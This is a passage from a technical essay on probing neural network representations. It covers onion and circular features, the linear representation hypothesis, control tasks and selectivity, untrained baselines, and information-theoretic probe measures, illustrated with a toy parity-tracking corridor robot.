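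Csordás and colleagues first used distributed alignment search to look for a separate linear subspace for each position. A swap counted as a success if the network then repeated the sequence with the right symbols replaced. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols, and finally an "onion" intervention that works differently:

| Numbers in the state | Sequences repeated correctly | Linear, single symbols | Linear, pairs | Onion |
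|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the smallest networks, each symbol has its own direction, which is the same wherever the symbol appears, and its position determines how far the state moves in that direction. A toy version shows how this works. Suppose we store three moves, each +1 or −1, in a single number:

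*h* = 4*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + *x*₃.

For the moves +1, −1, +1, the number is 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. Since 3 is positive, the first move must be +1. Subtracting its contribution of 4 leaves −1, so the second move is −1. Subtracting that move's contribution of −2 leaves 1, so the third move is +1. The name "onion" comes from having to peel off the layers in order. A linear decoder with a threshold can read the first move, but it gets the second right for at most six of the eight possible sequences and the third for at most five.

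The recurrent network removes its layers in the same way. It outputs the symbol with the largest scale, receives that symbol back as its next input, and removes it from the state, which exposes the next one. Csordás and colleagues trained probes on the networks whose state has 64 numbers. A linear probe and an ordinary multilayer probe both failed to decode the whole sequence at once. Probes that decoded one symbol at a time and used each answer to find the next succeeded, and one designed for the onion format was 98% accurate. So replacing the linear decoder with a modest neural network would not have been enough to recover the sequence.

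No reasonable redefinition of the variable makes the individual symbols linearly decodable here. Defining the variable as the weighted sum *h* would only rename the state. The toy example does pass the reversed test of Kutluozen and colleagues, because *h* is a linear function of the three moves even though the moves aren't linear functions of *h*. Under a linear definition, a network doesn't contain a sequence even if it goes on to repeat that sequence with 97% accuracy.

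This refutes the claim that networks encode everything linearly, but it may not matter much for world models. The task is to memorise a list, so the state resembles the copying robot's log more than a running estimate of the robot's position. An onion also only suits a network that reads its memory in a fixed order, and Csordás and colleagues found that large enough networks learned linear subspaces instead. They did not test transformers, but they suspect that large language models may be under similar pressure, because these models fit very many features into relatively few activations.

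In the table, the onion intervention also worked about as well in the largest networks, which had linear subspaces, as in the smallest. Csordás and colleagues think this is because both kinds of network store the symbols by gradually shutting out new input, which the onion method can imitate. Its success alone therefore doesn't establish which format a network uses. The case for onion representations in the small networks also depends on the failure of the linear interventions there.

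### Days in a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) looked for features that span more than one direction. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into sums of a few directions from a large learned set, and grouped similar directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year lay on circles in calendar order. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use the circles for calculations such as adding a number of days to a weekday.

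Any two unrelated features span a plane, so a truly two-dimensional feature needs a stricter definition. A feature is reducible if its coordinates can be shifted and rotated so that it splits into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts. A circle is not reducible, because knowing one coordinate of a point leaves at most two possible values for the other.

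Whether the circle defeats a linear decoder depends on what we ask for. If day *k* lies at an angle of 2π*k*/7 and has coordinates (*u*, *w*), a decoder can compute a score for each day,

*u* cos(2π*k*/7) + *w* sin(2π*k*/7),

and choose the highest. These scores are linear and always pick the right day. But if we number the days from 1 to 7 and ask a linear function of *u* and *w* for the number, it can explain only 66% of the variance, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle and far apart in the numbering. As with the compass heading, using a sine and a cosine instead makes everything linear again. Engels and colleagues say themselves that their features are linear in the sense of lying in a small linear subspace, and nonlinear only in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension. Their circles are evidence against decoders that read a single direction, but not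 against linear decoders in general.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026), the newest study of the weekday circle, also questions what the points between the days mean. Engels and colleagues had found that mentioning an early or late time of day moved the representation towards the previous or following day, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta and colleagues tested this continuity in Llama-3.1-8B, with further checks on Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. They fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days, moved the activations around it in equal steps at an early layer, and measured the effect on later layers. The output changed very little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays. Moving the activations at a layer close to the output gave a smoother response.

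None of the inputs tested filled the gaps between neighbouring days on the circle. For sentences with explicit clock times, 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the circle's plane. Within that plane, the time shifted a day's position by at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Steering along the circle hardly affected the model's prediction of the hour a train would depart, whereas steering in a direction outside the plane moved the prediction by one or two hours. Nearly 50,000 excerpts of ordinary web text also left the gaps empty.

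Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. If so, the sensible variable is a category with seven values, which a linear decoder can read. A decoder that reports a continuous angle would go beyond the evidence, because it would assign times to points between Monday and Tuesday that the model doesn't seem to use to represent times. The result concerns one concept and doesn't show that other curved representations are discrete.

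### Where the linear representation hypothesis stands

By September 2026, there were enough examples for and against the linear representation hypothesis that Lee and colleagues no longer consider it useful to ask whether it is true. Following Lewis Smith, they distinguish in their survey between a strong version, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, and a weak version, that some are. Onion representations are evidence against the strong version, and so are circular ones if a feature has to be a single direction. The survey also lists spirals that several language models use for numbers in two-digit addition, and a similar structure for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B.

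The weak version has plenty of support. Studies have found linear directions for the sentiment of film reviews, political perspective and many other features, and adding such directions often changes a model's output as expected. It is also plausible that networks would learn linear features, because each layer begins by taking weighted sums, which makes these features easy to read. Nanda and colleagues note that each neuron can easily pick out a different combination of them. But the weak version is almost impossible to refute, because it claims only that some features are linear, and its defenders can always reply that a counterexample wasn't one of them.

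Lee and colleagues avoid this by tying each claim to a particular feature, model, layer and set of inputs. They also distinguish whether a feature is linearly decodable from whether the network uses it. But their proposal doesn't determine which feature to choose. It allows both the false claim "Othello-GPT represents black and white linearly" and the true claim "Othello-GPT represents mine and yours linearly", and neither is enough to determine whether the network contains a model of the board.

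If the strong version were true, we could justify using only linear decoders, because networks would store everything they know in a form that a linear decoder could read, given suitable labels. The weak version allows some variables to be stored in other ways, so a linear decoder's failure is not good evidence that a variable is missing. Success with a more powerful decoder isn't decisive either, since Sutter and colleagues used a nonlinear map to align an algorithm with untrained networks. The survey describes work by White and colleagues in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. The structure may be stored nonlinearly, or the probe may have done more of the parsing. A decoder that is allowed to multiply pairs of activations would work for both the masking robot and Othello's colours, but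 not for the onions.

The survey also describes work on which facts language models encode linearly. Hernandez and colleagues found that a linear map could take a model's representation of a country to that of its capital, but a linear map did not work for companies and their chief executives, even though the models had learned both relations well. Merullo and colleagues later found that such maps tend to exist when the two names often appear together in the training data. If a definition allows only linear decoders, a model could therefore count as containing the capitals but not the chief executives, even though it can answer questions about both.

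## What do control tasks and selectivity show?

When a powerful probe succeeds where a linear one fails, the powerful probe may be computing the variable itself. Control tasks are meant to measure how much the probe contributes. The researcher replaces the real labels with random ones, which the network would not be expected to represent, and trains the same kind of probe again. If the probe does almost as well on the random labels, its success on the real ones is weak evidence that the network represents the variable.

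Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the method for language models. One of their tasks was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads a word's representation and chooses among 45 tags, such as "plural noun". The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary, keeping each tag about as common as it is in real text.
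2. Give every occurrence of a word its random tag, whatever the sentence. If "river" happens to draw "adverb", it counts as an adverb everywhere.
3. Train one probe on the real tags and another of the same kind on the random tags, using the same representations.
4. Test both on new sentences and subtract the accuracy on random tags from the accuracy on real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

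The random tags follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. This works on new sentences because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. The probe has to guess the tags of the remaining words.

Their other task was to find the word on which a given word depends grammatically. The answer is a position in the sentence, so Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always choosing the word itself, the first word in the sentence or the last.

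They probed the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model. For dependencies, the counterpart of a linear probe is a bilinear one, which scores a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of their activations. The last column shows the selectivity after Hewitt and Liang used the control tasks to choose better settings for each probe:

| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity | Selectivity, chosen settings |
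|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 | 16.6 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 | 15.4 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| Dependency | One hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 | 6.2 |
| Dependency | Two hidden layers | 93.9% | 92.0% | 1.9 | 3.0 |

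For parts of speech, the larger probes gained 0.1 points on the real labels and more than 20 on the random ones, so their small advantage could easily come from memorising. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal. Dependencies are a harder case, because the probes with hidden layers were three to five points more accurate than the bilinear one. Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may miss some of ELMo's information about sentence structure. (Their text gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7 with default settings, but according to their table that figure belongs to a version with dropout.)

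Dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training, was the most popular way to constrain a probe. It helped the bilinear probe but slightly lowered the selectivity of both part-of-speech probes with hidden layers. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better. The one-layer probe then scored 97.2% on real tags and only 80.6% on random ones. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for parts of speech, but it made the dependency probes much less accurate.

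Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. These are the part-of-speech results for ELMo's two layers and for an untrained recurrent network running on ELMo's word vectors:

| Representation | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | One hidden layer: accuracy | One hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
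| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 8.8 |

Probes predict parts of speech slightly more accurately from layer 1 than from layer 2, where they do hardly better than on an untrained network. But selectivity is clearly higher on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 rely more on recognising individual words, which is harder to do from layer 2. They describe layer 2 as more selective for every probe, although their table shows slightly higher selectivity on layer 1 for the bilinear probe (6.7 against 6.2).

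It doesn't follow that layer 2 contains more grammar. A layer can gain selectivity just by losing track of which word it is representing.

### Selectivity in the corridor

We can run the same procedure on the corridor robots by treating each history of ten moves as a word. We assign a random label, +1 or −1, to each of the 1,024 histories, then train and test the decoders on all of them.

| Robot | Decoder | Parity | Random labels | Selectivity |
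|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Unrestricted | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Tracking | Linear | 100% | about 52% | about 48 |
| Masking | Unrestricted | 100% | about 52% | about 48 |
| Expanding | Linear | 100% | 100% | 0 |

On the copying robot, an unrestricted decoder can look up the label for each log. The tracking robot's state takes only two values, each shared by 512 histories, so a decoder must give the same answer for all 512. It does best by choosing the more common label in each group, which on average is right for about 265 of the 512 histories, or 52%.

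The masking robot's state also contains no information about the moves beyond their parity, so even an unrestricted decoder can't memorise the labels. Selectivity is useful here because it lets us use a nonlinear decoder where a linear one would miss the variable. The expanding robot, however, stores the product of every subset of moves, so every function of the moves is linear in its state. A linear decoder therefore fits the random labels perfectly and has zero selectivity, even though the parity is one of the robot's coordinates.

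A linear decoder therefore has a selectivity of 48 on one robot and 0 on another. Selectivity depends on both the decoder and the representation, and a low value doesn't mean that the robot failed to compute the variable.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found the same dependence in GPT-2. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that puts learned vectors in front of the input and lets GPT-2 itself produce the tag. They then reset all of GPT-2's parameters to random values and repeated the test:

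| Probe | Trained: real tags | Trained: random tags | Reset: real tags | Reset: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Multilayer | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

For all three probes, accuracy on random tags was lower with the reset GPT-2 than with the trained one, so it doesn't depend on the probe alone. Prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three on the trained model, at 19.8 points. But it learned almost nothing from the reset model, which suggests that the prompting probe itself contributes little to the accuracy.

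In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, probes learned random tags more easily from an untrained network than from ELMo. This may be because the untrained network still received ELMo's trained word vectors, from which a probe could identify the words.

### Untrained networks

Researchers used untrained networks as a baseline before control tasks existed. These networks have learned nothing, so a probe's success on them must come from the input, the architecture or the probe.

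*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared recurrent networks trained on four tasks, including translation and predicting neighbouring words, with one that had random weights. Probes with a hidden layer of 1,000 units predicted parts of speech and supertags, a set of 1,327 finer labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. When trained on all the labelled sentences, probes on the untrained network scored only 3 points below those on the best trained network for parts of speech and 8 points below for supertags.

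With 1% of the labelled sentences, the best trained network lost 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags, while the untrained network fell below every trained one and did worse than giving each word its most common tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that with plenty of data, the probe identified the neighbouring words from the untrained network's state and memorised which tags went with which combinations. To check this, they trained probes to name nearby words, and these probes worked better on the untrained network than on any of the trained ones.

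Like the copying robot, the untrained network therefore preserved the input, and the probe did the remaining computation. The amount of data the probe needed showed this, and description-length methods express that amount in bits.

An untrained baseline can also mislead in the other direction. In the Othello experiments, a nonlinear probe recovered the board from the trained network but not from the random one. This difference alone doesn't rule out that training only taught the network to store the moves in a form from which a probe can compute the board more easily. Beating an untrained network shows that training changed the representation in a useful way, but not that the network computed the variable.

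### Shuffling environment variables

For facts about the world, the simplest control is to shuffle the facts. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict the coordinates and population of cities and countries from language models' representations of their names, and whether two countries share a border. For the control, they randomly reassigned the answers, so that Paris might get the coordinates of Lima. Coordinates and populations have no percentage accuracy, so they measured

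error reduction = 1 − (error on real values / error on shuffled values).

This score is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than on shuffled values. For city coordinates, a probe with one hidden layer scored from 0.42 on GPT-2 to 0.67 on Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. Even so, the average location error was 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres. Probes for borders were 81% to 87% accurate, with a selectivity of 30 to 37 points.

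The control accuracy for borders was close to 50%, which is what guessing would give. Liétard and colleagues tested their probes on examples held out from training, so memorised random answers were of little use. In Hewitt and Liang's control, by contrast, the words recur at test, so memorised answers can help. *Refit the Probe* (2026) also shuffled labels between inputs, in networks trained on tasks that include parity. The control probes got between 49.8% and 50.2% of the parity labels right, and the real probes at least 99.97%. In designs like these, selectivity mostly measures how much better than chance the probe does on new inputs, and it is a poor measure of how much the probe could memorise.

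Shuffled labels can still reveal a flaw in the measurement. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, looked for the answers to simple tasks in the activations of six language models. One task was to name the colour of an object, and a probe succeeded if the right colour was among its ten best guesses. The two-layer probes succeeded 82% to 88% of the time, but the control probes, trained on shuffled colours, succeeded 88% to 99% of the time. There are so few common colours that ten guesses cover nearly all of them, and without the control Nadaf would have reported six false positives.

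The failed control doesn't show that the colours are missing. Nadaf also applied each model's own output layer directly to its intermediate activations, and for the base version of Gemma-2 this recovered colours often enough to meet the paper's low standard. With ten guesses allowed, the probe could hardly have beaten its control. Nadaf nonetheless counts three of the six models among the cases where no decoder could find the answer.

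A probe can also use time as a shortcut. If a robot vacuum cleaner always starts from its charging dock, a probe could predict its position fairly well from activations that track elapsed time, even if they held no record of where the robot went. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, faced a similar problem with language models that reason step by step. They took the internal state at each word of the reasoning and inserted it into a run where the model had to answer at once. They then used a linear probe to predict which states would lead to the right answer. But states from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came.

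One control, the origin control, assigns one random label to all states at the same position in the reasoning, so a probe can learn the labels only by identifying the position. A second, the within-position control, shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. This keeps the success rate at each position but removes the link between labels and particular questions.

They scored the probes by the probability that a successful state ranks above an unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is chance. These are averages over 25 reasoning tasks:

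| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The real probes beat the within-position control on every task in both models, so they were not just reading the position. When testing for a world model, this control is the more useful of the two because it checks for a specific way a probe could succeed without the variable.

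### Changing the rules

None of these controls deals directly with the copying robot, where the question is whether the probe is computing the variable from a log. Jin and Rinard (2023) devised a test for this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*.

Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter transformer on 500,000 short programs for Karel, a simulated robot that turns, moves and handles markers on an 8-by-8 grid. Each program came with five examples of the grid before and after the program ran, but never the states in between. After training, the model wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new examples. They then trained probes to recover three facts about the robot as the model wrote each instruction: its direction, how far it had moved from its start, and whether it faced an obstacle.

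A sceptic could say that the model's activations record only the starting grid and a list of instructions, and that the probe has learned to execute those instructions. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. They tested it by changing what the instructions mean. In the "flip" version, left and right turns swap. In the "adversarial" version, "turn right" means move forward, "move" means turn left, and the other three instructions also change. They reran the same programs under the new rules and trained new probes to predict the new states from the original activations. If the activations hold only this record, the new probes should do as well as the old ones.

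They did worse. These are the scores for the robot's current state, averaged over the three variables with a geometric mean:

| Probe | Original rules | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The larger drops under the adversarial rules are hard to interpret. Four of the five instructions now turn the robot, compared with two originally, so its direction may be harder to compute even from a log. The flip rules are a fairer comparison, since they mostly produce a mirror image of the original path. The drop under the flip rules is smaller, but it is good evidence against a pure log because it was absent early in training, when the model wrote the same few programs over and over, and grew as the model learned to write correct ones.

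The test can't measure how much of the original score came from the model. A powerful probe could read the original state from the activations and convert it to the flipped one, which would hide the model's contribution. The two-layer probe lost only 1.7 points under the flip rules, and it could have reached 80.6 either by converting states or by executing a log.

In the corridor, the result depends heavily on which new rules we choose. Swapping "stay" and "step right" would be useless, because in ten moves the number of stays is even exactly when the number of steps is, so all our robots would pass or fail together. Suppose instead that the last move no longer counts, which makes the new variable the product of the first nine moves. A decoder that can multiply will compute this from the copying robot's log as easily as it computed the parity. On the tracking robot, every decoder drops to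 50%, because the robot has stored only the product of all ten moves.

### Decoders that are language models

Some recent decoders are themselves language models. A researcher gives the decoder a target model's activations and asks a question about them in plain English. This decoder class is enormous, and the decoder also contains its own information about the world.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two such methods. Patchscopes inserts a single activation vector into the decoder without further training, while LIT trains the decoder to answer questions about activations. The test questions were about facts such as a country's currency. The baseline was an ordinary copy of the model that received the original text instead of activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the baseline each answered 64% of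 the questions correctly, and Patchscopes answered 38%. With Ministral 8B, the baseline answered more questions correctly than either method.

They then trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary language model, which scored 82% on the currency questions, compared with 79% for LIT. Here, real networks carried out the unrestricted decoder's method of recovering the input and computing the answer from it.

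Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested whether the decoders' answers came from the target model's activations or from what the decoders had already learned. They invented people, complete with names and attributes, and trained only the target model on their biographies. Unlike a control task, which uses labels that the network can't have learned, this test uses facts that the decoder can't have learned, so a correct answer would have to come from the activations. Neither method produced a single correct answer, although the target model had learned the facts.

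They also tried the reverse, training the decoder on invented people that the target model had never encountered. Accuracy should then have been zero, but it ranged from 12% to 50% across the questions and methods. Lucky guesses may explain part of this, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but any answers the decoder had learned must have come from its own training. A fluent and correct description is therefore poor evidence about the target model when the decoder could have produced it from the text. The experiments used small models, and they don't rule out that such decoders sometimes read information from activations.

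### Memorising and computing

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the standard check on a probe, and takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property. The copying robot in the corridor is a counterexample. A decoder that can multiply any subset of the robot's ten moves and reverse the sign of the result recovers the parity perfectly. On random labels, the best of these products is right only about 55% of the time, because there are far fewer products than ways to label 1,024 histories. The decoder's selectivity is therefore about 45 points, even though the robot has only kept a log and the decoder has done all the multiplying.

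We can also pair the expanding robot with a decoder that may read only one coordinate, again with either sign. The coordinates are the same products, so this decoder gives the same answers as the other on every history. Its accuracy is therefore the same on the parity, on random labels and on any other control. But here the robot does the multiplying and the decoder only copies the result. We can't distinguish these two cases by comparing accuracies, so we need some other reason to say that multiplying ten numbers is too much work for a decoder but copying one is not.

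Random labels test a decoder's capacity to memorise, because they have no pattern to exploit. Parity has a very simple pattern, so a decoder suited to it can compute it with little capacity to memorise. Jin and Rinard similarly argue, about programs, that random labels for each state would destroy the structure a probe needs to execute a log, so a probe that fails on random labels might still be executing one. Their own test uses other regular functions instead, but someone has to decide which functions are as easy to compute from a log as the original function.

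Selectivity also has no set threshold. Hewitt and Liang used it to compare probes, and chose the probes' settings by hand to balance selectivity against accuracy. Nadaf counts an answer as decodable only if selectivity is at least 5 points. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) treats selectivity below 10 points as consistent with finding no information about the answer. Its control task gave each question in a multiple-choice test of vision-language models a fixed random answer. The two papers measure accuracy differently, but neither derives its threshold from anything. A probe with a selectivity of 7 points could meet Nadaf's threshold but not the one in *Cosine Misleads*.

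## Can a decoder be charged for its complexity instead of capped?

A cap on the decoder treats all functions in a class as equally acceptable and forbids all others. A linear cap excludes the masking robot's decoder, which multiplies two numbers. If we loosen the cap to allow products, we also admit the copying robot's decoder, which multiplies ten. In 2020, four groups of researchers proposed graded measures. One measures how well the permitted decoders perform, and the others measure how much complexity or training data a good decoder needs.

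### Usable information

An intercepted message in code carries all the information in the plain text, but only someone with enormous computing power could extract it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that reflects this. They start with a family *V* of permitted decoders, each of which reads the representation *R* and gives a probability for every value of the variable *T*. The uncertainty that remains is the best average score any of them can achieve:

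*H*_V(*T* | *R*) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*(*T* | *R*), over all decoders *f* in *V*.

Let *H*_V(*T*) be the best score without seeing *R*. The usable information is the difference:

*I*_V(*R* → *T*) = *H*_V(*T*) − *H*_V(*T* | *R*).

If *V* contains every function, usable information equals mutual information. If *V* contains linear functions that predict a number with a fixed margin of error, it equals *R*² times that number's variance. Usable information is never negative, and it is zero if *R* and *T* are independent. It is easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of samples and is looser for more complex families.

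Computation can increase usable information. In the corridor, let *V* be the linear decoders with a softmax. The copying robot's log has 0 usable bits about the parity, and the tracking robot's state has 1. Multiplying the ten moves together makes the bit usable, even though the mutual information is 1 bit both before and after. The masking robot's state also has 0 usable bits. A linear threshold gets three of its four states right, but a linear decoder that must output probabilities loses at least as much on the fourth state as it gains on the others.

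Xu and colleagues describe such increases as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) gives a better description, which is that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses usable information to compare representations. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls it "observer-relative" and cites as an advantage that it puts many comparisons on one scale, in bits.

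The answer is now a matter of degree, but decoder complexity is still capped, because every decoder in *V* is allowed without a penalty for its complexity. If we add all products of coordinates to *V*, the copying, tracking and masking robots all score 1 bit.

### Paying for the decoder in bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) penalizes the decoder's complexity. In its setup, Alice knows the representations and the labels, Bob knows only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

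Suppose that Bob knows the corridor robot's final state for each of the 1,024 possible runs. Sending him the parities outright costs 1,024 bits. Alice could instead send a decoder and let Bob work out the parities. Suppose they have agreed that every decoder is a product of chosen coordinates, possibly with its sign reversed. For the tracking robot, Alice picks one coordinate out of 16, which takes 4 bits, and adds 1 bit for the sign. For the masking robot, she picks one of 120 pairs, which brings the total to about 8 bits. For the copying robot, there are 8,008 ways to choose ten coordinates, and the total is about 14 bits. (She would also have to say how many coordinates she is choosing.)

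If the decoder is imperfect, Alice must pay for its errors too:

total = bits for the decoder − sum of log₂ *p*(correct label | state).

Sending every weight of a neural probe at full precision would be very wasteful, so Voita and Titov use two cheaper codes. In the variational code, Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a prior *α*, a probability distribution over the weights. Alice then chooses a second distribution, *β*, that minimises

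KL(*β* ‖ *α*) − average under *β* of the sum of log₂ *p*(correct label | state).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the number of bits needed to specify the probe. A weight that can vary widely without spoiling the predictions adds few bits, because Alice need not specify it precisely. The version they use also prunes neurons the probe doesn't need.

In the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She and Bob agree on its architecture, its random starting point and the training procedure. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels outright. Both of them train the same probe on these labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the data each time. With *K* possible labels and *t*₁ labels in the first block, the total is

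*t*₁ log₂ *K* − sum of log₂ *p*(correct label | state) over the later blocks,

where each block uses the probe trained on the blocks before it. The code is short if the probe learns the rule from few examples.

Voita and Titov returned to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task on ELMo, with its real and random tags. Sending the tags of all 950,028 training words without using the representations would take about 5.2 million bits. These are the results for a probe with two hidden layers, with code lengths in thousands of bits:

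| Representation | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: random | Variational code: real | Variational code: random | Online code: real | Online code: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the random tags took 64% more bits with the variational code and 75% more with the online code. Voita and Titov write that the code was twice as long, but their figures don't quite support this. After pruning, the probe for real tags had 33 and 49 neurons in its hidden layers, compared with 214 and 137 for random tags. They repeated the test on the word vectors with ten probe settings. The probe was more accurate on the random tags in eight of them, but the code for the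 random tags was longer in all ten.

Code length also separated a trained ELMo from one with random weights above the word vectors. On a similar tagging task, layer 1 accuracy was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one, while the online codes were 192,000 and 294,000 bits long. The trained network had the shorter code in almost every comparison across seven language tasks. The exception was the variational code for layer 2 on coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), which was slightly shorter for the random network. The online code for the same layer and task was clearly shorter for the trained network. Researchers still use these codes, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

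Graded measures can disagree, though. The code for the real tags is shortest on layer 1, but selectivity was mostly higher on layer 2. This may be because words are harder to identify on layer 2, which would raise selectivity without shortening the code for the real tags.

We can work out the online code exactly for the corridor robots if Alice and Bob use an ideal learner that gives equal weight to every signed product consistent with the labels so far. Each new label then takes either 1 bit or none. For the copying robot, each of the ten moves may or may not be in the product, and the sign may be positive or negative, so 11 labels take 1 bit each and the other 1,013 take none. The tracking robot's labels take 2 bits in total and the masking robot's take 3. The copying robot needs the most bits, but compressing 1,024 bits to 11 still looks like strong evidence of structure, even though its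 state is only a log.

### Plotting accuracy against complexity

A description length adds the bits needed to describe the decoder to the bits needed to correct its errors. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) keeps complexity and accuracy separate. Earlier that year, Pimentel and others had argued for using the strongest possible probe. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues agree that accuracy alone tells us about the sentence rather than the representation, but they show that preferring simple probes also leads to absurd results.

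They train many probes and keep the Pareto optimal ones, those for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Each representation's score is the area under the curve these probes form, called the Pareto hypervolume. For linear probes, they measure complexity by the rank of the weight matrix (the number of independent directions the probe reads) or by its nuclear norm, which reflects the overall size of the weights. For neural probes, they measure it by how accurately the same architecture memorises training data in which the labels of individual words have been shuffled. A variant shuffles the words as well.

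With linear probes and complexity measured by the nuclear norm, BERT did worse on parts of speech than vectors that only identify the word. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, this was true at every level of complexity. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to the task, because looking up each word's tag in a dictionary was already 86% accurate in English. The nuclear norm may also be partly responsible because, like reverse predictivity, it depends on the scale of the representation. Larger activations let a probe do the same job with smaller weights. The norm also covers only the probe's weights, so it leaves out what the word-identifying vectors learned when they were trained along with the probe.

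They then tried a harder task, dependency parsing, in which the probe must find the word that each word in a sentence depends on. Using memorisation as the measure of complexity, they got a hypervolume in English of 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText's fixed word vectors. BERT also scored higher than fastText in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but slightly lower in Marathi, at 0.25 to 0.27.

For the corridor robots, we can consider only decoders that multiply coordinates and measure complexity by the number of multiplications. The tracking robot's parity can be decoded with 100% accuracy using no multiplications. For the masking robot, accuracy is 50% with none and 100% with one. For the copying robot, it stays at 50% until the ninth multiplication, which raises it to 100%. These curves describe the robots well, but the area under them depends on where the complexity axis ends. The copying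 robot scores 55% of the maximum if the axis ends at 10 and over 99% if it ends at 1,000. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the axis has to end somewhere, and recommend showing the curve along with the score.

### How much data does the decoder need?

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that description length and accuracy can each favour one representation on a small dataset and another on a large one. They plot a probe's loss, the average of −log *p*(correct label) on new data, against the number of examples used to train it. The probe's validation loss is the height of this curve at one dataset size, and its online description length is the area under the curve up to that size, so both depend on the size chosen.

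Their theoretical example is a parity much like the corridor's. Suppose a faulty tracking robot stores the wrong parity 10% of the time. A decoder that knows this error rate needs 0.47 bits per label, however many runs there are. With the ideal learner, the copying robot's labels need 11 bits in total. The faulty tracker therefore gives the shorter code for up to 23 runs, and the copying robot's log gives the shorter code from 24 runs onwards.

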